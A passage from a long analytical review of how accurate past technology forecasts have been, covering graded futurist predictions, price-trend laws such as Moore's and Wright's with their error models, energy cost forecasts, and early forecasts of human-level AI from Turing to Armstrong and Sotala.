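Experts' long-range forecasts did poorly in Mullins's analysis, which drew on 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and United Nations population projections. Bryce extracted 769 forecasts but could establish the outcome of only 435, and Mullins dropped 12 of those as outliers. Of the remaining 423, 36% were hits. *The Year 2000* had 12 hits out of 32.

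| Method | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 58 | 17% |

(Two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each are left out.)

Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts were about events that had happened at all, compared with 52 of the 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. This is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and about half of the quantitative ones were projections of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. The gap may reflect the quality of that report, and the difference between forecasting populations and forecasting inventions, more than the ability of experts in general. The RAND report was also hard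 to grade. For example, it predicted a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

Two of Mullins's other conclusions need correcting. One is that every method beat a random guess. The experts scored below the 21% that Mullins calculated for guessing. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins took a failure to show this as evidence that the method was better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios did clearly beat the random guess, though it was easy to beat.

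Mullins also concluded that forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late. But an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened, and 187 of the 423 had not. When the missing event is an invention, the forecaster was too optimistic by an amount nobody can yet measure, and the early and late errors balance only because the calculation omits these cases.

The hit rate hardly changed with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 34% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. Longer forecasts did have more room for error, since the window is three years either side for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. Still, Fye and colleagues used the same window and found that accuracy fell sharply after ten years. The mix of subjects can't explain the difference, because Mullins's technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. The choice of documents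 might explain it, since Open Philanthropy had picked them partly for their analytical rigour.

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result. They collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Where the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The predictions' average score was 0.76.

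Predictions about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright found a similar split between computing and everything else, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. This difference is the most consistent finding in the three studies that compared technologies. It is also more trustworthy than any of the overall hit rates, because within each study the same people applied the same rules to both groups.

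### What each study counts as a hit

The overall rates run from 14% to 76% largely because the graders were looking for different things.

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 on technology | Event within 30% of the horizon, either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
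| Mullins | 423 on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | The same | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | A tested system exists, is on sale or is in experimental use anywhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a robot scout for 2020, and a company put one on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a hit because the robot existed by 2020. Under the rule in the two Bryce studies, it would be a miss because 2005 falls outside the window of 2011 to 2029. If the robot had gone on sale in 2025 instead, Kott and Perconti would count a miss, but the prediction would be a hit under the Bryce rule.

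Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if a working system existed, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, even when engineers can build it. That standard is reasonable for deciding what research to fund but less useful for learning what will be in common use. The forecasters they assessed also had an advantage, since a major US weapon commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use. A well-informed officer in the 1990s could have known about some of the weapons of 2015 from projects already under way.

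These hit rates all leave out developments the forecasters failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. A forecaster could get all 81 predictions right and still leave an army unprepared for the one technology that mattered. Kott and Perconti also rewrote hedged statements, such as "it is possible, if research succeeds", as flat claims that the technology would exist, so their grades can't show whether the forecasters knew which predictions were doubtful.

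### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor also known for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, put Albright's advice about trends to a severe test. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail.

In October 2010, Kurzweil reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and counted 127 as correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces an earlier count, in which he judged 89 of 108 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited outside graders and reported their verdicts in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

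| Who graded the 2009 predictions | Right, wholly or mostly |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine assessors | 42% |
| A separate group of volunteers | 30% |

The nine assessors rated 46% of the predictions false or weakly false, and the separate group rated 57% that way. Armstrong, the organizer, was the most generous of his assessors, so hostility on his part doesn't explain the gap between these ratings and Kurzweil's own.

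Part of the gap comes from how strictly graders read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses. This is wrong if it means that ordinary people would wear them. A grader could mark it right because some people had such displays, but military pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so on that reading it was hardly a prediction. Other predictions leave less room for argument. He expected people to create most text by speech recognition by 2009, and they didn't.

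Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 34 volunteers graded 105 of them, and 52% of the grades were a flat "false". Grades on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. Kurzweil's own review came too early to cover these predictions.

He had expected that by 2019 household robots would be everywhere, paper books would be almost obsolete, and the law would forbid people to drive on highways unassisted. Besides faster chips, these changes depended on manufacturing, law and whether people wanted the products. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" was a much safer bet on the same trend, because it was true whatever businesses used the computers for.

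Some of the predictions Kurzweil got wrong now seem to have been early. He predicted that by 2019 people would mostly talk to their computers, through assistants with personalities they could choose, and that machines would make their own art and music. This describes 2026 better than 2019, although people still use keyboards. He deserves some credit for predicting what would happen, but a company that had planned around his dates would have lost money.

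### Karnofsky and Luu on how to grade futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether a poor record among past futurists was a good reason to ignore long-range forecasts about AI. He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade forecasts from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right, which reduces the risk of selecting people for their lucky guesses. Some of that risk may remain, since science fiction probably stays famous longer if its predictions come true.

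Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and graded each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky looked at predictions made at least 30 years ahead and left the ambiguous predictions and near misses out of his hit rates. They count as misses in the last column of the table.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with the third group as misses |
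|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov got 10 of 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books", which Karnofsky thinks would have been impressive even in 2004. Asimov also expected much ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less striking and thought Heinlein's record looked really bad. Overall, he judged the three mediocre but far from clueless.

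Dan Luu, a software engineer, has graded futurists much more harshly. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their predictions exactly as worded, giving no credit for being roughly right. Only three had made enough precise predictions for him to give a percentage. They scored 3%, 7% (Kurzweil, with 4 right out of 59) and 10%.

Luu's two main objections to Karnofsky's figures are that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb marked some statements as right that don't predict anything. One was a string of questions from Asimov about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Arb acknowledged that the predictions were usually very vague and hardly ever named a date and a measure. But Luu accepts that even after correcting for near misses, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did considerably better than the futurists on his own list. Counting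 near misses as misses lowers the three hit rates by only 3 to 9 percentage points, as the last column shows. The vague statements matter more, and nobody can correct for them without regrading everything.

Regrading doesn't necessarily resolve the question either. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both identified, and it was generally harsher. Ten predictions are too few to show which grader was better, but if graders disagree on anywhere near three in ten, the choice of grader could change a hit rate by more than the difference between Asimov's and Heinlein's.

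Luu also objects to the way Karnofsky used the grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. The figure of 52% false is a share of all the grades given by volunteers, who didn't all grade the same predictions. Luu instead averaged the grades for each prediction and rounded to the nearest point on the scale. By this method, only 3 of the 105 predictions are "true", compared with 12% of the individual grades. He takes this as evidence that Karnofsky was too kind, but averaging pulls results towards the middle of the scale, so it also cuts the share rated plainly "false" from 52% to about 30%. Kurzweil's record for 2019 is poor by either method.

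Luu did find some people with good records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions made in 2004, mostly for the following five to ten years, and Luu was impressed by Microsoft executives' internal memos about the internet in the 1990s. He credits their deep knowledge of the subject. If he is right, technology differs from the political questions Tetlock studied, where specialists had little advantage. But Luu admits that he chose these people because he remembered them as accurate, so their success doesn't show how often experts like them are right.

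The two also disagree about what this record implies for AI. Karnofsky argues that Asimov and the others were mostly making offhand guesses, while people now forecasting advanced AI survey researchers, weigh arguments and state probabilities. He thinks their forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's, which were right on about half of the hard questions. Luu replies that stating a probability adds nothing if the most important number behind it is a guess, as he says the future price of computing power is in one of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts.

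Karnofsky's evidence is enough to show that long-range technology forecasts aren't always worthless. But it doesn't support giving a particular AI forecast a 50% chance, because a hit rate depends on which predictions people choose to make. For example, Heinlein's hit rate is higher because he predicted that there would be no time travel.

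## Price trends against expert judgement

Grading old technology forecasts requires interpreting prose, which causes much of the disagreement about hit rates. Prices require less interpretation. Using only the prices up to a given year, a researcher can extend the trend by a fixed rule and measure how far the result was from the actual later price. This method also avoids the hindsight in Albright's advice about trends.

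Solar panels are the best-known case. In 1956, enough panel to generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared this fall with the prices of two rival energy sources. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any trend, and the cost of American nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled. These differences are obvious in hindsight, but a forecaster in 1985 would have needed to know how far to trust such trends and whether people who knew the industry could do better.

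### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the name for a broader claim, that the inflation-adjusted cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

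Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying the cost of aircraft, related cost to the total number of units ever made:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−w)

The constant a sets the scale and w sets the speed. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same share every time. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Under Moore's law the cost falls at the same rate whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law a government can speed up the fall by paying for more production.

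*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four others on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. The researchers made forecasts from past dates using only earlier prices, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A law that used only annual output, and so captured economies of scale but not accumulated learning, did worse on short-term forecasts. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws had more parameters to adjust, so it fitted random variation in the data. It matched past prices well but predicted later ones so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

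Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tie because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, they describe the same curve if output also grows exponentially. Solar prices were falling by about 10% a year, and Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of output at roughly three years. These figures imply a fall of about 26% with each doubling, so a forecaster can state the trend either by year or by doubling of output.

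The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of output changes. If solar output started to double every ten years instead of every three, the price would keep falling by about 10% a year under Moore's law, but by only 26% a decade, or about 3% a year, under Wright's law. The database contained too few cases like this to show which law is right. Wright's law also had an unfair advantage in the hindcasts, because it used each industry's actual later output, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

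A forecaster also cannot use one law to check the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that in the vast majority of cases the two laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging their forecasts would therefore remove very little of the error.

### How wrong a price trend is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond wanted a forecast that came with a tested range of error. An ordinary trend line treats an unusually expensive year as a temporary departure, after which the price returns to the line. They assumed instead that the effect of each year's surprise lasts:

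log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

This is a random walk with drift. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in log cost, and the volatility, K, is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The forecaster estimates the drift by dividing the total change in log cost over the last m years by m. The forecast log cost t years ahead is the latest log cost plus t times this estimate.

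Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year and add up, which contributes tK² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it comes from only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and the mistake repeats in each of the t years, which contributes t²K²/m. Adding the two gives:

variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

If a forecaster has 20 yearly price changes for a technology with a drift of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15, the central forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's price. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, so the standard deviation is about 0.58. One standard deviation either side of the central forecast runs from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or about 21% to 66% of today's price, and about two-thirds of outcomes should fall in that range.

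| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's price | Range with 5 past changes | Range with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 38–97% | 42–88% |
| 10 | 37% | 16–84% | 21–66% |
| 20 | 14% | 3–61% | 5–35% |

When the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, the two sources of error are equal. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty is about what the trend is.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected price records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts from every possible past year, at horizons of up to 20 years, estimating the drift each time from just five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to shocks that tend to persist, so that one year of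 unusually fast progress often follows another. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon. In the worked example, this correction widens the range to about 17–80%.

The forecasts had no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend implied, though there were fewer data. Longer price histories gave better forecasts, which suggests rates of improvement are fairly stable. The fastest trends were also the least steady. The price of American milk had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, compared with −0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing.

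The test was easier than real forecasting for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to fit the same errors it was meant to explain. When they estimated it directly from the price records, the figure was too small. It is still impressive that one number could fit 20 different horizons. The second and more important reason is that they used complete price records to decide which technologies were improving, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to treat as unknown. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude it.

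For solar modules, they used 33 yearly changes and found the same drift and volatility as in the worked example. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 a watt in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly $0.05 to $0.42. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Experts and energy models

Governments planning energy policy often rely on expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give a central estimate and a range for a future cost. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared such estimates, and forecasts from four models that used Moore's or Wright's law, with the costs observed in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear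 electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen by splitting water.

The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should have contained the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. This may be partly because the models' ranges were wider, as they generally were in the 2030 forecasts that Meng and colleagues also compared. The medians are better evidence that the models were more accurate. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' medians were closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies.

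Both groups were too pessimistic, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as many governments adopted supportive policies and markets shifted. If so, the six results are closer to one or two independent tests than to six. The forecasts also extended at most ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

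Wind power costs also fell faster than either experts or the long-term trend suggested. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports a 2015 survey of 163 leading wind specialists, whose median expectation was that costs would fall 24% to 30% by 2030. Costs soon fell much faster than they had expected. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that, over about five years, onshore wind costs fell 35% to 46% per doubling of output, two to four times the long-term rate.

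Experts may be cautious partly for social reasons. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar has done it. But experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

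The largest errors about solar came from the computer models of the economy and energy system that inform international climate policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The table shows the yearly rates compounded over the decade.

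| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Most optimistic projection | Under 6% | Over 54% |
| Long-run solar trend | About 10% | About 35% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

The average projection was too high by a factor of almost four, while the long-run trend was too high by a factor of less than two. Way and colleagues add that a forecast published in 2010 and based on Wright's law came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models.

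The 2,905 projections are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only nine modelling teams. The teams also called them projections because they did not mean them as forecasts. But a planner who treated them as forecasts would have greatly overestimated the cost of solar power.

Many of these models already contained Wright's law, but their builders had added limits on how fast the world could install solar panels, and "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. The models calculate the cheapest path and often assume perfect foresight, so without limits they would project solar plants being built implausibly fast. However, the builders had little evidence for where to set the limits, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The models would have predicted prices better if their builders had trusted the trend more.

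Regular feedback hasn't entirely corrected this caution. The research firm BloombergNEF can compare its solar forecasts with actual installations every year, yet its first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10% too low since 2011, according to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries*.

The case for trends over experts rests heavily on one group of researchers. Farmer co-wrote the studies with Nagy, with Lafond and with Way, and Way also worked on the comparison with expert surveys. They publish their methods and much of their data, but most of them have spent years developing the models that outperform the experts.

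### Where extrapolation fails

A short or erratic price record gives a poor estimate of the trend. Way and colleagues hindcast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers with Wright's law, again using actual later output. For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, although the ranges were wide enough to reflect that. With so few data, the forecaster's assumptions matter a great deal. *The structure of technological learning* shows that electrolyser projections can differ materially even at the same assumed learning rate, depending on whether the forecaster assumes, for example, that production experience in one region lowers costs in another.

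Trends also break. The cost of building coal plants fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. Solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, had become much more expensive. Farmer and Lafond's records include several breaks, so their error ranges allow for breaks of the size and frequency seen in the past. A forecaster who expects something without precedent in those records, such as a war that cuts off the main producer, has to use judgement to adjust the forecast for it.

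Forecasters can also predict a technology's price well but its use badly. In the same paper, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error range and warned that output seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In late 2026, solar power is still far below that share, although it became cheap even faster than its trend implied. Even with cheap panels, solar projects need grid connections, storage and permission to build.

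Technologies that have no price yet are the hardest to forecast. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has been in commercial use for about 50 years without getting cheaper, and forecasters in later tournaments overestimated both it and green hydrogen. Before a product is on sale, it has no price record to show whether it will get cheaper, as solar panels did, or fail to, as carbon capture has. Expert opinion is often the only source available at that stage, however poor its record.

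A long price series is of limited use if the product keeps changing, as televisions did while their quality improved. People forecasting human-level AI had a more basic problem, because they could extrapolate the falling price of computing but had no record of how much computing such a machine would need. The AI test scores that researchers now extrapolate came much later.

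## Forecasts of human-level AI from 1950 to 2013

The first people to forecast human-level AI, several of whom had founded the field, had no trend to extend, so they had to rely on their own judgement. Their predictions now circulate mostly as one-line quotations, often with the wrong date or without context, which affects how wrong they look.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an "imitation game". In the version now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?*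 (2026) notes that the 70% figure belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, although people often take it as the test's pass mark. Turing thought that winning outright would take much longer. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

No program could do this in open conversation by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats. This narrowly met Turing's figure, but the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and poor English excused its mistakes.

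*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. They correctly identified the human in only 27% of games when the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, and in 64% without that instruction. Both results fit Turing's prediction. However, interrogators were right only 77% of the time against ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which suggests that Turing's threshold is easier to meet than it sounds.

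Longer conversations are harder for machines. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. That result gives good reason to doubt that the model could pass a longer test, but Turing's prediction was about five-minute conversations. It came true 14 years late if the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy counts as a pass, and 25 years late if it doesn't. The rule in the two Bryce studies would allow an error of 15 years on a fifty-year forecast, so Turing's prediction would count as correct only with the earlier date.

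### Simon and Newell's ten years

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the American AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell chose a much closer deadline, making four predictions for the next ten years. Simon had first read the text as a lecture in November 1957, so the predictions fell due in late 1967.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
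| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996; AI proved far more important results in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; in 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a program's piece for genuine Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Has not happened |

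Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions. In extracts quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they describe their program for finding proofs, a machine that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and another that composed music a competent judge found interesting. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". Each program worked on a small, well-defined problem, and Simon and Newell assumed that progress would continue at the same speed on large problems.

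A computer took 40 years to become chess champion, instead of the predicted ten. Some early AI researchers also believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its success gave little indication of when general intelligence would follow.

### Simon, Minsky and Good on general intelligence

In a separate review from that of *The Year 2000*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts. One of the most quoted is Simon's statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is often dated 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do what it is relatively best at. These included jobs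 that required flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in later surveys means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. He is right that Simon didn't expect machines to be cheaper at everything. But Simon doesn't qualify his technical claim in the passage, and that claim was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong in 2026, most obviously for manual work. His list of the jobs that people would keep has proved much more accurate.

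Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about 30 years, the 1967 forecast was wrong by a wide margin.

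Minsky may not have made his most notorious forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes feats by a Stanford robot that nobody had shown Darrach, according to a researcher there. But Minsky's claim that he had really expected AI in four to 400 years is hard to check, because the earliest source Muehlhauser found for it dates from 1981. Minsky's track record should include the 1967 quotation but not the 1970 one.

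The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, revised his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would start designing better machines in 1978, and in 1970 he put the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" at about 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 16 to 24 years away when he gave them.

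### Dreyfus and other sceptics

The best-known critic of these forecasts was the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. Dreyfus argued that AI kept repeating a cycle in which an early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and it did by the mid-1970s. He also argued that people rely on context and unconscious recognition to understand ambiguous language, and that computers, which work differently, could not do the same.

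Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but pushed his claims too far. Dreyfus wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers and that the long-run hope lay in machines that were not digital. Two years later he lost at chess to an MIT program. In 2011 IBM's Watson, a digital computer, beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of ambiguous wording. The language models in Jones and Bergen's tests also run on digital computers.

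Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously. He thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on hand-written rules for manipulating symbols. On that reading, Dreyfus's central claim has held up well, because the systems that now handle ambiguous language learned to do so from examples. But his advice was still poor, because he saw no way for researchers to use digital computers that would lead directly to intelligence.

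Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a less famous but more accurate sceptic. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. That fairly describes the artificial neural networks that now do both. In the 1961 discussion Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked whether he would live to see the results. "I find the future more difficult to talk about", Pierce added. In 1963 Shannon said that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

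The optimists were also unusual in their field. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. That was also too early, but by much less than the predictions people still quote.

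### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala attempted the first large analysis of such forecasts. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

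Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Some cases needed guesswork. For example, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, because the second can be read as a range that starts on the date of the forecast.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and probably reasoned in the same way. They added that the 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. That comparison is weak because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, which excludes anyone who had looked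 a century ahead.

They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a jibe that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support it.

The conclusion about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecast was reached, in which "expert authority" meant roughly an expert's unexplained opinion. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but had already repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

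Grace's project, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's forecast, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. The table combines Armstrong's recalculated shares with the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

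| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups now look quite different. People working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, and outsiders expected it latest. The specialists may know something outsiders don't. It's also possible that people who believe AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, which would make the field optimistic even if nobody in it had special knowledge. The data can't separate these explanations, and since 2000 they include only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the other groups.

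The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead was weaker but still present, with 36% of all the predictions in that range. AI Impacts also found that forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted human-level AI about equally far in the future, although the six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

### Which parts of a prediction to trust

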